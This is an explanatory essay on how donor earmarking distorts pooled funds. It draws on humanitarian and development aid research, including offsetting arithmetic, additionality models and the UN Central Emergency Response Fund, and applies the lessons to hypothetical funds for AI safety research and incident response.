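# Earmarking and selection bias in pooled funds for safety research and incident response

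## What pooled funds are and how donors attach conditions to them

In a pooled fund, several donors pay into a single account, and one administrator makes grants from it under common rules. Governments use pooled funds for disaster relief, and companies in some industries use them for shared research. More recently, AI companies and philanthropists have set up pooled funds for AI safety research, and there are proposals for funds to pay for investigating AI incidents.

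Donors often earmark their contributions, which means they set conditions on how the fund may use them. An earmark can be as broad as a theme or region or as narrow as one named project. Because of earmarks, the fund may support different projects from those it would have chosen using its own criteria. The size of the difference depends on the earmarks, the fund's rules, and how far the administrator can shift unearmarked money away from projects that earmarks already cover, a practice known as offsetting.

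Most of the vocabulary comes from humanitarian aid, where donors and aid agencies have agreed on definitions and publish figures. In *Can pooled funds transform humanitarian governance?*, the political scientist Maryam Deloffre gives a stricter definition than the one above. Under her definition, donors to a pooled fund do not reserve their money for a particular organisation or project, and a collective process inside the fund picks the recipients, so no donor decides alone. A fund full of narrow earmarks would barely meet this definition. By Deloffre's figures, the UN's global emergency fund and its country funds together received about $1.6 billion in 2024, about 6% of the humanitarian money the UN tracked that year.

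### Why donors pool their money

It is hard to keep the results of safety research from those who didn't pay for it. Suppose ten AI companies each gain 30 cents from every dollar spent on research into a hazard they share. A company that spends a dollar alone loses 70 cents, although the ten together receive $3 in benefits. If all ten pay a dollar, each receives $3 and is $2 better off. But a company that pays nothing while the other nine each pay a dollar is $2.70 better off, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

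In *Financing the Humanitarian Public Good*, Saez, Konyndyk and Worden (2021) see the same problem in disaster relief, which they describe as a global public good funded by voluntary grants. They propose that a critical mass of donors move to collective funding together. A common fund helps because donors can see one another's payments and make their own conditional on them. Donors may still be tempted to let others pay, since nobody has to join.

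Timing also matters for incident response, because nobody knows in advance whose system will fail or when, and a collection that starts after the event comes late. Deloffre puts the usual delay for humanitarian appeals at around three months, compared with a few days for the UN's country funds. The Red Cross and Red Crescent emergency fund can accept a request within 24 hours and pay within 72. To pay this quickly, a fund must hold money in reserve before an incident occurs. A drawback of pooling is that the fund adds another intermediary, which may charge for handling the money.

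### One contribution, from pledge to report

Suppose an AI company pledges $5 million over two years to a fund for safety research. Although the pledge is only a promise, the company can use it to bargain by not naming the sum until it has seen a draft of the fund's strategy.

The promise is paid under a contribution agreement, a contract between donor and administrator that sets out the amount, payment dates, required reports and any earmark. Weinlich, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Earmarking in the Multilateral Development System*, found that documents on earmarked contributions to development agencies, including contracts and evaluations, are typically not public, and that the agencies' regular governing bodies have little say over how the money is used. Other donors to the same fund may therefore not know what the company has asked for. A donor can earmark money for a window, a part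 of the fund with its own purpose, criteria and budget. Education Cannot Wait, a pooled fund for schooling in emergencies, had three windows when it drafted its earmarking policy. Donors could earmark for a window, a region or, for multi-year grants, a theme.

Next the board adopts a strategy and divides the budget. In one respect a board seat is more valuable than an earmark, because it gives the company a say over everybody's money, not just its own $5 million. Board rules also affect who gets grants. Deloffre compared the UN's country funds for Afghanistan, Myanmar, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and concluded that two kinds of rule change were decisive in moving money to local organisations: limits on who may apply, and reserved places for local groups on advisory boards. Those rules served a declared policy, but a donor with enough influence on a board could use the same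 rules for its own purposes.

The administrator then publishes a call for proposals, and much of the selection happens through its wording. A call for "methods of testing deployed language models" excludes work that would qualify under a call for "research on risks from AI". Researchers whose work is excluded don't apply, so nobody has to reject them.

Reviewers score the proposals that arrive, and a committee or the board decides. If the company has a veto, it can block a proposal but cannot choose which proposals to fund. After a few vetoes, the staff will probably stop sending up proposals of that type. The fund often pays grantees in instalments, and the company may pay the fund the same way. If so, the company can withhold the second year's money if it dislikes the first year's grants. At the end, the grantees submit their reports, the fund reports to its donors, and the donors decide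 whether to renew their funding.

A donor doesn't have to say that it might not renew its funding, because an administrator that depends on a few large donors can guess what would displease them. Donors do cut their funding. In UN Transcripts' *Evidence in an Era of Change* (2026), a machine-made record of a UN meeting, the director of the aid evaluation network ALNAP reports that 13 of the 20 largest humanitarian donors cut their giving in 2024 and that the United States cut its own by 55% in 2025. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses multilateral bodies, points out that UN agencies that depend on earmarked money are especially vulnerable to sudden cuts because they have little room to move funds between programmes to cover the gap.

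Earmarking statistics count only one of these points of influence, the condition in the contribution agreement. A fund could report no earmarks and still follow its largest donor closely, through the board, the call for proposals or the fear of losing the next payment. To guard against that, it needs a firewall, meaning a rule or structure that keeps donors out of decisions on projects, grantees or publication.

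### The four degrees of earmarking

The standard scale comes from *The Grand Bargain* (2016), an agreement that 18 donors and 16 aid organisations endorsed in Istanbul. Its annex sorts contributions into twelve types under four headings. The last column below shows what each heading could mean for a safety research fund.

| Degree | What the donor fixes | Example from the annex | Equivalent in a safety research fund |
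|---|---|---|---|
| Unearmarked | Nothing beyond the recipient's mandate, or a large part of it | A core contribution to an agency's budget | Any project within the fund's mandate |
| Softly earmarked | A region, a broad objective, a country's pooled fund, or a few countries to leave out | Money for health, or for Africa | Research on testing AI models |
| Earmarked | A country, or a part of an objective | Money for malaria within health | Tests for help with biological weapons |
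| Tightly earmarked | A project, or goods for a set place and purpose | Rice for school feeding in one country | One named team's benchmark |

The donors among the signatories aimed to make 30% of humanitarian contributions unearmarked or softly earmarked by 2020. The signatories agreed in 2020 to count only these two degrees of earmarking as flexible, according to the UN-led committee that coordinates aid agencies (IASC, 2023).

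The scale has some oddities. For example, money for one agency's work in Sudan counts as earmarked, while money for the UN's pooled fund in Sudan counts as softly earmarked, presumably because the fund still has to choose among agencies and projects. When the fund pays that money out, it counts as earmarked in the statistics.

A more serious difficulty is that the scale mostly measures how narrow a condition is rather than how far it diverts the recipient from its own priorities. A tight earmark for the fund's own top-priority project changes nothing by itself. The annex comes closest to capturing diversion in its last type, a project that a donor initiates to suit its own priorities and that lies outside the agency's strategic plan. According to the annex, the agency then becomes a service provider. Weinlich and colleagues likewise warn against treating every restriction as an imposition.

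### How much money donors earmark

Researchers at ODI, a London think tank, calculated from the UN's tracking service that in 2024, the latest year with figures, donors earmarked or tightly earmarked 62% of the humanitarian aid they gave to international organisations and 85% of what they gave to local and national ones, a group that includes governments. The local and national share rose from 57% in 2023, largely because of Saudi payments to the government of Yemen. The main Western donor governments earmarked or tightly earmarked 68% of the money they gave to UN agencies.

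The labels are too unreliable to show that donors met the Grand Bargain's target, even though a figure of 62% would mean that 38% of the money to international organisations was flexible, which is above the target. ODI found an EU payment for school repairs in Ukraine that the tracking service listed as unearmarked. The European Commission's humanitarian department told the Grand Bargain that it had tightly earmarked 98.58% of its 2024 money, while the tracking service put 2% in that class. Donors who have promised flexibility have little reason to overstate their earmarking, so ODI treats its percentages as minimums. The Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance* concludes that the effort to reduce earmarking has stalled. DEC (2026), from the British charities' Disasters Emergency Committee, repeats a 2016 UN panel's figure that donors earmarked 85% of the funds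 going to the six largest UN agencies. That figure covers a different set of recipients, so the difference between 85% and 68% is weak evidence of progress.

The share of flexible funding varies by agency. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, received $3.5 billion in voluntary contributions in 2025 and counts 34% of that as flexible, including $728 million with no earmark.

In the UN's wider development system, which includes its humanitarian agencies, the earmarked share has stayed near four fifths. It was 79.4% in 2017 according to Weinlich and colleagues, and 83.5% in 2022 according to UN (2024) figures. UN (2025) figures imply 81.2% in 2023, when earmarked contributions fell faster than core ones. The OECD's *Financing from the multilateral development system* gives a much lower figure for 2024, with earmarked money making up 13% of what multilateral bodies paid out. That total includes the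 development banks, which can expand their core resources by borrowing on capital markets, so the figure is weak evidence of how donors treat a fund that depends on grants.

### Selection bias and its three forms

Selection bias here means a systematic difference between the projects a fund supports and those its stated criteria would select, caused by who does the choosing. In statistics, the term has a different meaning that concerns samples. Random mistakes by reviewers do not count as selection bias because they are not systematic, and neither does faithfully applying poor criteria. Showing the bias requires knowing or estimating what the criteria would have selected, which is usually the hard part.

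Earmarking can affect which problems get money. Development Initiatives' *Multi-year humanitarian funding* reports that aid organisations see donors' stipulations on country, sector or activity as pushing their programmes towards priorities set in advance, even when the grant runs for several years. These organisations receive the grants, so they have an interest in looser conditions. But Education Cannot Wait's *Earmarking and Attribution* (2018) gives a fund's perspective and also warns that narrow earmarks risk diverting the fund from its agreed strategy to the priorities of individual donors.

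Earmarking can also affect which grantees get money. The largest dataset on this comes from *What determines earmarked funding to international development organizations?* (Eichenauer and Reinsberg, 2017), which covers more than 100,000 earmarked projects that 23 donor countries financed through 290 multilateral institutions between 1990 and 2012. Donors claimed to use this channel differently from their bilateral aid, but both went to the same recipient countries. This is consistent with donors carrying their own preferences into common institutions, but doesn't prove it, because both kinds of aid might follow need. The recipients are also countries, so the result is only a rough guide to how donors would choose among laboratories.

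Lastly, a donor that influences a study's design, its publication or the grantee's next grant may bias the study's reported findings, even if the choice of topic and team was sound. An AI company that pays for tests of its own models has an obvious stake in the results. Earmarking statistics cannot detect this bias, and a firewall around project selection will not prevent it unless it also covers publication.

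### Why donors earmark

Donors have legitimate reasons for wanting a say in how their money is spent. Ministries have to explain to parliament and taxpayers what the money bought, and companies have to explain it to their shareholders. This is easier with a named project than with a share of a common budget. Education Cannot Wait acknowledges in its draft that some donors face political constraints or internal policies that require an earmark. Donors may also know things that the administrator does not. An AI company, for example, has seen its own models fail in ways that no outside reviewer has, and could be a better judge of which problem is urgent.

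Donors also earmark because they distrust the administrator. Saez and colleagues interviewed officials from 14 of the largest humanitarian donors, which together gave more than 80% of official aid in 2020, and found limited confidence in the joint plans that are supposed to rank needs. The estimates of need come from the agencies that will spend the money. Those agencies have two reasons to ask for more: they expect to receive less than they request, and they finance their core staff from programme overheads. Removing earmarks therefore doesn't guarantee neutral choices if the body making them has a stake in the result. The signatories of the Grand Bargain acknowledge that donors will give more flexibly once they have more confidence in how agencies set priorities. The same interviews showed that donors' own strategic priorities also shape their response to a crisis.

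The argument for earmarks that matters most to a fund's finances is that they bring in money donors would not otherwise have given. Education Cannot Wait's draft makes this claim, and Eichenauer and Reinsberg cite a first statistical analysis that found earmarked aid to be additional, though they caution that the analysis needs refinement. If one of the ten companies from earlier earmarks its dollar for a project worth $1.10 to itself and 10 cents to each of the other nine, it gains by paying, where before it lost, and the group receives $2 of benefit. The same dollar without an earmark would have produced $3. The earmark is therefore worth $2 to the group if the company would otherwise have stayed out, but costs the group $1 if the company would have paid anyway.

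## How donor choice distorts a common budget

The ten-company example assumed that each earmarked dollar moves a full dollar from the fund's preferred project to the company's. In a fund with several projects, it may move much less, or nothing, because the administrator can offset the earmark by shifting unrestricted money to other projects.

### What offsetting can undo

Suppose the fund's criteria give each project i a target tᵢ, and the targets add up to the whole budget. Donors earmark eᵢ for project i, and the administrator distributes the unearmarked remainder. The administrator can add money to a project but cannot take earmarked money out of it. Where eᵢ is larger than tᵢ, the excess is therefore stuck. Adding up the excesses gives the smallest misallocation that any administrator can achieve:

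Σ max(0, eᵢ − tᵢ)

Misallocation here means the total money projects receive above their targets. It always equals the total shortfall in the other projects, because targets and allocations add up to the same amount. The administrator minimizes misallocation by giving unearmarked money only to projects that are still below target. Those projects can always absorb all of it, because their shortfalls before it is distributed add up to the unearmarked money plus the excesses.

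In this example, a budget of 100 has targets of 40 for project A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. The table compares an administrator who offsets the earmarks with one who ignores them and divides the unearmarked money in the usual proportions.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 35 earmarked for A, offsetting | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
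| 35 earmarked for A, no offsetting | 61 | 19.5 | 13 | 6.5 | 21 |
| 60 earmarked for A, offsetting | 60 | 20 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 60 earmarked for A, no offsetting | 76 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 36 |

When donors earmark 35 for A, an administrator who offsets adds 5 and has 60 left, exactly what the other three projects need, so the earmark doesn't change the allocation. When donors earmark 60, A gets 20 more than it needs and the other projects get 20 less. The formula determines the size of this shortfall but not how it is divided. The table assumes equal percentage cuts, but the administrator could also fund B in full, give C the remaining 10 and give D nothing.

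The share of a fund's money that is earmarked is a poor measure of distortion. If donors earmarked a fund's entire budget of 100 in the same proportions as its targets, no money would be misplaced, whereas a single earmark of 15 for a project with a target of 10 would misplace 5. A project outside the fund's criteria has a target of zero, so every dollar earmarked for it is misplaced. Heavy earmarking does, however, leave the administrator less unrestricted money to offset distortion. In the UN development system, where about four fifths of revenue is earmarked, an administrator with a budget of 100 would have only about 20 for this.

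Narrow earmarks are more likely to distort a budget because small projects have small targets. Suppose A's target of 40 is divided equally among four studies. An earmark of 35 for A as a whole still changes nothing, but an earmark of 35 for one study misplaces 25. Earmarks from different donors can also exceed a target together even if each is below it. If two donors each earmark 25 for A, the total is 10 over its target, and if their agreements are confidential, both donors may be unaware of this.

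### Why an administrator may not offset

The formula takes the targets as given, but a board may never have ranked its projects, or its members may disagree about the ranking. A donor who believes that A deserves 60 will see an earmark of 60 as a correction, and the formula cannot show who is right. It also treats projects as perfectly divisible. If D is a study that costs 10 and receives only 6.7, the fund has to drop D or take the missing 3.3 from B or C. The formula also leaves out the value of a reserve for unpredictable incidents and any influence that donors have on what the research finds.

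Even with agreed targets, offsetting may be impractical. The fund may have committed its unearmarked money before the earmark arrives, or its staff may know how to supervise A but not D. The administrator may also be reluctant to offset, because a company that earmarks 35 for A and later learns that A received no more than it would have without the earmark has a reason not to renew.

Waddington (2004), in *Does earmarked donor funding make it more or less likely…*, argued that a government that offsets health aid by moving its own money away from an activity donors already support is often behaving responsibly, because it avoids paying twice. In the 1980s donors mostly funded primary care, so governments paid for hospitals, and critics then accused those governments of neglecting primary care. The danger is that a ministry that has stopped paying for vaccination may not start again when the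 outside money ends.

Waddington also described an effect opposite to offsetting, in which an earmark pulls other resources towards the donor's activity. Earmarked health funds usually paid for drugs, vaccines and transport, on the assumption that staff and clinics already existed, and local budgets had to supply the rest. In the 100-unit example, suppose each earmarked dollar for A requires another 40 cents for staff and computing, which the donor does not cover. An earmark of 35 then commits 49 to A, and 9 is misplaced even though the earmark itself is below target.

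Donor-funded projects can also create costs that continue after the funding ends. In Kenya, outside funding added two vaccines to the routine immunisation programme, and its annual cost rose from $0.23 to $0.63 per person. Someone else had to cover that cost once the outside funding stopped. A safety fund could face the same problem if a company paid for the first two years of a monitoring system that needs upkeep for ten.

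Waddington argues from examples and does not statistically compare earmarked and unearmarked aid. Her article shows that these distortions can happen in a budget, but not how often they do. She accepts some earmarks and advises donors to align them with government priorities and use existing procedures.

### When permission to earmark enlarges the fund

So far the budget has stayed at 100 whatever the rules. Suppose instead that the fund would receive 100 if it banned earmarks and 130 if it allowed them, with 90 of that earmarked for A. If it allows them, the administrator has 40 left for B, C and D, the same as when donors earmarked 60 out of 100, so the three projects again get 20, 13.3 and 6.7. D gets a third less than under the ban, even though the fund is 30% larger.

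This happens because permission to earmark brings in 30 of additional money but also lets existing donors tie up 60 that was previously unrestricted. B, C and D together need 60 in unearmarked money to keep their original sums, so donors could earmark up to 70 of the fund's 130 for A without taking anything from the other projects.

The larger fund may do more good even when some projects lose money. With 90 tied to A, A gets 50 more than under the ban, and the others get 20 less. The fund then does more good overall if an extra dollar for A does, on average, more than 40% as much good as a dollar taken from the others. This condition is easy to meet if A is a broad field with plenty of unfunded work, but hard to meet if A is a single team that already had all the money it could use.

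The outcome therefore depends on how much of the earmarked money is additional, which is hard to observe. Hilary Sunman, an economic adviser at the British government's aid department, argued that much of it was in her reply to Waddington, *Earmarked funds and sectorwide approaches can encourage harmonization* (2004). She pointed out that private foundations were unlikely to put money into a government's general budget, but that private sources had supplied nearly $1 billion to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, well over half of its committed funds. Earmarked multilateral money for health had also grown by more than other health aid had fallen. The new funds did not start that fall, which began before they expanded, but they could have prolonged it.

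Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, report that earmarked money rose from almost nothing in 1990 to about half of development organisations' funding in 2020, while core funding stayed roughly stable. They conclude that earmarked money mainly added to core funding. But core funding could also have stayed stable because donors earmarked money they would otherwise have added to it, and the article acknowledges that this question is open. It also cites research showing that the public in donor countries prefers earmarked contributions, which gives governments a reason to choose them whether or not they give more as a result.

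A randomised comparison would be more informative. A fund could invite some prospective donors to direct their gifts, offer others only the common pool, and compare the totals. This requires many donors, so a safety fund with five large corporate donors could not learn much from it. The companies would also have a reason to bargain over the result, because a donor that would pay without an earmark gains by claiming that it would not.

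### One pool for donors with different interests

Donors to an unearmarked fund cannot support one of its projects without also supporting the others, an arrangement economists call bundling. *A Case for Bundling Public Goods Contributions* (Ghosh, Karaivanov and Oak, 2007) uses a mathematical model to compare separate contributions to two public goods with contributions to a common pool that finances both. The pool produced higher joint welfare when incomes were very unequal or when everyone had the same preferences. In some cases, welfare rose even though contributions fell, because the smaller sum went to a better mix of goods.

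A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why a pool can work better when wealth is unequal. A rich company gains $1.20 from every dollar spent on project A and 90 cents from every dollar spent on B. A university gains 10 cents from A and $1.50 from B but has no money to contribute. If the company can choose, it pays only for A, because every dollar for B would lose it 10 cents. Each dollar then produces $1.30 of combined benefit. If the only option is a pool that divides its money equally between the projects, the company gains $1.05 from each dollar and still pays. The combined benefit rises to $1.85 per dollar because half the money goes to B, which benefits the university much more.

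The pool fails if the company cares a little less about B. If it gains only 70 cents from a dollar spent on B, a dollar in the pool is worth 95 cents to it, so it contributes nothing. Letting it earmark for A would bring back the $1.30. A ban on earmarks can thus improve the allocation if the main donors still find the whole package worth funding, but it can lose the money altogether if they don't. Some intermediate designs avoid this all-or-nothing choice. *Participatory Funding Coordination* (Aziz and Ganguly, 2021) studies rules that select projects jointly but charge each donor only for projects it approves.

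### Donors who forbid offsetting

Offsetting preserves the fund's priorities but reduces the effect of the donor's earmark. Suppose a fund has 100 in unearmarked money and receives a new gift of 30 for A. If it keeps its priorities in the same proportions, it will aim to spend 52 on A, 39 on B, 26 on C and 13 on D, which it can do by cutting its own spending on A from 40 to 22. Total spending on A then rises by only 12, although the donor gave 30 for it.

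A donor that anticipates this may demand a promise that its gift will come on top of what the fund already spends. US law sets a similar rule for some federal education grants, which must supplement other public money rather than replace it. Under such a promise, A gets 70 and the others keep their original 30, 20 and 10. Nobody gets less than the year before, but B, C and D together get 18 less than they would if the fund could offset the gift freely.

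Jaag (2026), in *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy*, builds a general model of this conflict. A government has a fixed budget, several donors give to different public services, and each gift may come with a promise that limits how far the government can cut its own spending on that service. The strongest promise, which Jaag calls baseline additionality, keeps the government's original spending intact. He contrasts it with a more demanding test, portfolio preservation, which requires that a service end up with at least what it would have received if the government had been free to offset all the gifts.

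His worked example shows how a service can receive a fully additional gift and still end up with less money than it would under free offsetting. The government has 30 and spends 10 on each of three areas. One donor gives 5 to the first area and another gives 1 to the second, bringing the total to 36. With free offsetting, each area gets 12. The second area gains 2 from a gift of 1 because the government moves some of its own money there from the first area. If both donors obtain the strongest promise, the government must provide at least 15 for the first area and 11 for the second, and it puts the remaining 10 into the third. The small donor's gift is now fully additional, since the government still spends its original 10 on the second area. But that area gets 11 instead of 12, because the large donor's promise prevents the government from moving money out of the first area.

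Jaag proves that no set of promises of this kind can avoid the loss when a service's original budget plus its own gift is less than free offsetting would provide. If the government spends constant shares of its total resources, a service can avoid the loss only if its share of all gifts is at least as large as its share of the government's priorities. In the example, the second donor supplies one sixth of the gifts for an area that has one third of the priorities. If that donor gave 4 instead of 1, free offsetting would yield 13 for each area, while the strongest promises would yield 15 and 14 for the two areas with donors. Both donors would be better off, at the expense of the third area, which has no donor.

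If a company forbade offsetting in a safety fund, projects with small donors or none would be affected in the same way. The comparison is limited because Jaag uses no data and assumes that the government's budget stays fixed, that promises are enforceable, and that donors give the same amounts under every rule. Donors to a voluntary fund can leave, and those who give unearmarked money might give less if they saw that the administrator could no longer use it to balance other donors' earmarks.

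### What earmarks cost to manage

An earmark can cost money even when it doesn't change the allocation, because the donor wants separate accounts and reports. Heinzel and colleagues tested whether this burden affects results. They collected data on 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development lenders approved between 1990 and 2020. Most of the analysis concerns 6,246 World Bank projects, for which the Bank's evaluation group had rated the Bank's design and supervision from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 6 (very satisfactory).

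They compared projects that had at least some earmarked money with projects that had none, adjusting for country, sector and year of approval. The earmarked projects scored about 0.07 points lower on a six-point scale, a small difference. Among some 3,100 projects with cost records, the Bank spent around 1.5 times as much per year supervising an earmarked project as it did supervising a comparable one without earmarks.

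Donors may have picked weaker projects, which would make earmarking look more harmful than it is. To address this, Heinzel and colleagues used differences among the Bank's 17 loan types. Donors prefer some types, so the share of earmarked projects of a given type in a given year helps predict whether a project has earmarked money, for reasons that may be unrelated to its quality. This method gives a loss of 0.47 points, about seven times the simpler estimate.

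That larger figure may be unreliable. Applied to costs, the same method implies that earmarked projects are more than 20 times as expensive to supervise, an estimate that is hard to believe and statistically very imprecise. Types of loan probably differ in other ways that affect performance and cost. The simpler estimates are a better guide to the size of the effect, although they may partly reflect which projects donors chose.

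The result also doesn't hold for every lender or measure. Earmarked projects at the African Development Bank scored clearly lower, by 0.39 points, but this estimate came from only 179 projects. The other three lenders showed no statistically reliable difference, and at one of them, the UN's agricultural development fund, earmarked projects scored slightly higher. At the World Bank, Heinzel and colleagues found a reliable earmarking effect on how well the Bank had done its part, but not on whether projects had achieved their objectives. They also found no loss of performance when donors co-financed a project alongside the Bank instead of paying through a trust fund. This fits their explanation, since co-financing requires less administrative work, although costs still rose. However, *Trust funds and the sub-national effectiveness of development aid* (2024) finds that earmarked World Bank projects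 have smaller development impacts, measured by economic growth.

For a research fund, the cost estimate is probably more useful than the performance scores, which evaluate large loans to governments. If supervision normally costs 6% of a grant and earmarking raises that 1.5-fold, to 9%, the earmark of 35 for A would add about 1 unit in supervision costs. That is a tenth of D's target, spent on reassuring a donor whose earmark left the allocation unchanged. The cost would be modest, however, if the earmark brought in 30 units of additional money. Standard reports for all donors would reduce the cost while still letting them earmark.

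### When an earmark improves the allocation

Earmarking does not always harm a fund. In one of the earlier calculations it does no harm to the allocation, and in another the additional money outweighs the damage. Some earmarks may also put money to better use than the allocations they replace.

In *Earmarking could be beneficial*, another reply to Waddington, Musgrove (2004) disputed her claim that paying for drugs but not staff distorts local spending. In many health systems staff are hard to hire, dismiss or move, so clinics can have plenty of nurses and few drugs. A donor who pays only for drugs may then be correcting an imbalance, and the staff time drawn to those drugs is well used. Musgrove added that a government may accept a programme just for the money and later come to value it, because it works or because patients would protest if it closed. In a safety fund, an earmark for computing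 could help in the same way if grantees had enough researchers but too little hardware.

Jaag's model contains a more general argument for small diversions. When the authority has allocated a budget as well as possible by its own standards, the last dollar does equal good in every project, so moving a small sum between projects does almost no harm. If the donor values its project for reasons the authority has left out, the move produces a net gain, provided that no other donor's project loses. The harm grows faster than the sum moved. If it grows with the square, misplacing 20 units does a hundred times as much harm as misplacing 2. Diversions that take money from other donors' projects can be harmful even when they are small. In Jaag's worked example, the smaller donor values its area two and a half times as highly as the larger donor values its own, and by his formula a rule that protects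 both gifts at the same rate initially lowers total welfare.

Both arguments depend on the donor's preference having value for others, and donors' record in aid is mixed on this point. Eichenauer and Reinsberg cite research that found signs of strategic donor interests in World Bank trust funds, especially in the types that gave donors more control. Debabar Banerji, a public health scholar who also replied to Waddington in 2004, described an international immunisation programme that required India's health services to give it top priority, damaged their other work and still fell far short of its goal of 85% coverage. He was a fierce critic of donor-led programmes and did not compare the results with what India would have achieved without the programme.

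The effect of earmarking also depends on what other money an organisation can spend. Weinlich and colleagues concluded that moderate earmarking could improve the development banks' lending if the banks avoided its problems, but that the UN's development agencies needed a larger share of core or softly earmarked money. The banks had much more money of their own to combine with the earmarked grants.

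A donor with good private information may not need an earmark, because it can show the board its evidence and ask for a higher target. If the board agrees to raise A's target from 40 to 60, an earmark of 60 no longer misallocates any money, and other donors can see why B, C and D have less. A donor that cannot disclose its evidence, perhaps because it concerns a vulnerability in a model already in use, has a stronger case for earmarking. The board then has to decide how much of its budget to allocate based on evidence it hasn't seen.

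## The UN Central Emergency Response Fund: unearmarked money for new and neglected crises

Even without earmarks, aid can be uneven because each government decides separately which disaster responses to fund, leaving some with most of the money they need and others with very little. The UN General Assembly created the Central Emergency Response Fund, or CERF, in 2005 to speed up the response to new emergencies and to fund aid in crises that donors neglect. The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, currently Tom Fletcher, decides where the money goes, and the UN humanitarian office, OCHA, administers it.

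### What donors favour when they choose separately

*Why do governments fund some humanitarian appeals but not others?* (Rost and Clarke, 2025) compares UN humanitarian appeals between 2000 and 2021 by the share of the requested money that donors provided. Need, donors' own interests and media coverage were all linked to that share, media coverage most consistently. According to a summary of the results in *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* (Dellmuth and Rost, 2026), the share was 24 percentage points higher for crises with about 100,000 news articles a year than for crises with 100. For an appeal of $500 million, that is a difference of $120 million. If the share rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in articles, each increase adds 8 points.

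Donors also responded to some kinds of need more than others. Rost and Clarke found that appeals were better funded in countries hosting many refugees, but the number of displaced people made no difference. Countries with the worst human rights situations attracted less money and more democratic countries attracted more, which is hard to justify by need.

Journalists tend to go where a disaster is worst, so news coverage may partly reflect suffering that the need data miss. Rost and Clarke measured need in more detail than earlier studies did, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Aid officials interviewed for *The influence of news coverage on humanitarian aid* said that news reports led the public, charities and politicians to press them for additional emergency money. They denied that this pressure affected their annual budgets, which are much larger, and many said they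 gave more from those budgets to crises that the news ignored. Officials have a reason to present their routine decisions as unaffected by publicity, but if they are right, the bias comes mainly from money that donors add during the year.

In 2025 the UN plan for Ukraine, the best funded, received six times as large a share of its required funding as the plan for Honduras, the worst funded. Ukraine also matters more strategically to the main Western donors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of news coverage.

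### A ban on earmarks with a climate exception

CERF does not accept earmarked contributions, according to staff cited in Devex's *UN chief presses member states to support CERF's flexible humanitarian funding*. The one exception is the Climate Action Account, open to donors since late 2023, which finances aid that helps people cope with climate shocks. On the Grand Bargain's scale this would probably count as soft earmarking, because the donor fixes a broad objective. The account provided $10.5 million in 2024 and $9.5 million in 2025, the latter about 2% of the income CERF expected that year. In an overview of its 2025 allocations, CERF (2025) reported that it could not add climate money to its next round for neglected crises unless donors paid more into the account. Donors therefore determine whether this theme gets extra money.

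CERF bans earmarks but still falls well short of the $1 billion annual target that UN member states endorsed in 2016. Its *Facts and Figures* (2025) put projected income for 2025 at about $400 million, the lowest in a decade. Donors had announced $351 million at the pledging event a year earlier, and CERF reported that their announcements for 2026 were lower. CERF can spend more than donors announce at these events, because they often add money later and some carries over from year to year. It allocated $483 million between January and 2 October 2026.

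It is unclear whether CERF would have received more if it had accepted earmarks, because its income fell while many donors were cutting aid generally. But at least one donor was willing to give a large earmarked sum through the UN. The United States pledged $2 billion for UN aid in 2026, to be spent in 17 selected countries, according to Dawn's *US pledges $2bn for UN aid work*.

Even with its ban on earmarks, CERF has reason to fear losing a large donor. CERF says it relies on a core group of committed donors, and the United Kingdom alone has given nearly $2 billion since 2005, about a fifth of what the fund has distributed.

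### Setting the amount for a new emergency

CERF usually aims to spend about two thirds of its money on rapid response. In a paper updated in October 2025, CERF explained how it decides on this spending. The UN's most senior humanitarian official in a country normally submits one request on behalf of all the agencies there, and CERF doesn't consider requests from individual agencies. The main test is whether the emergency requires a significant expansion of aid. To judge this, CERF's staff look at how many more people need life-saving help and how badly, what that help would cost, and how much the country and the agencies already there can do. They also consider whether CERF money would make a difference.

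The staff then compare the request with past grants for similar emergencies. A regression model, based on data since 2014, estimates the range CERF would normally pay from four variables:

- the type of emergency
- the total cost of the response
- the number of people the response is meant to reach
- the country's score on CERF's index of risk and vulnerability

The British Government Actuary's Department reviewed the model and found it "well documented and fit for purpose". The staff adjust the model's estimate for local costs, access to the affected people, other available funding and the cash CERF has at the time. They recommend an amount to the coordinator, who decides.

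The model makes it harder to favour a crisis for its publicity, since news coverage isn't one of the four variables. But it estimates what CERF would usually have paid, which may differ from what would do the most good. If CERF had given too little to epidemics for ten years, the model's estimate for the next one would also be too low. Two of the variables, the cost and the number of people to be reached, depend partly on the recipient agencies' estimates. Publicity can still matter before anyone runs the model, because CERF watches news reports and social media for signs of new crises. CERF also uses famine projections, weather forecasts and automatic alerts on conflict and displacement, which should make it less dependent on what journalists cover.

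In the first days after a disaster, nobody may know how much damage it has done, so CERF can respond in two steps. It first pays an amount suited to a typical disaster of that kind, then adds more if the damage turns out to be much worse. The coordinator can act without waiting for a request, and agencies can start spending their own reserves before the grant arrives. Rapid response projects can start up to six weeks before CERF approves them, but not before the emergency begins. The share of projects using this option rose from 31% in 2019 to 50% in 2023.

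In December 2024 CERF made its first conditional allocation. Two days before Cyclone Chido reached Mozambique, the coordinator approved $4 million on condition that sustained winds at landfall were at least 118 km/h. The sum and the condition were already settled, so nobody had to argue about them during the storm, and CERF made the allocation final within hours of landfall, on a Sunday morning.

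### Automatic triggers

For some predictable hazards, CERF agrees a plan in advance that sets a forecast threshold, the projects that will start when the forecast reaches it, and the money for them. CERF calls this anticipatory action and had such plans in 17 countries by October 2025. Most cover droughts, floods and storms severe enough to occur only about once every three to five years.

Waiting for requests can delay CERF's aid. During the El Niño of 2015 and 2016, which brought drought and flooding to many countries, CERF often provided the first outside money, but an independent review found that in most cases country teams applied only after people were already suffering. In Bangladesh in 2024, by contrast, CERF released money 16 minutes after a flood warning, and its partners could reach communities five days before the flood peaked. In 2025 it released $38 million under similar early-action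 plans in eight countries.

Triggers move discretion to the design stage, when the coordinator chooses which countries get a plan. The criteria include how reliably the hazard can be forecast, whether agencies can carry out the work, and donor interest. Donors who cannot earmark their contributions may therefore still influence which countries get automatic money. The need for a forecast also favours storms and droughts over hazards that strike without warning.

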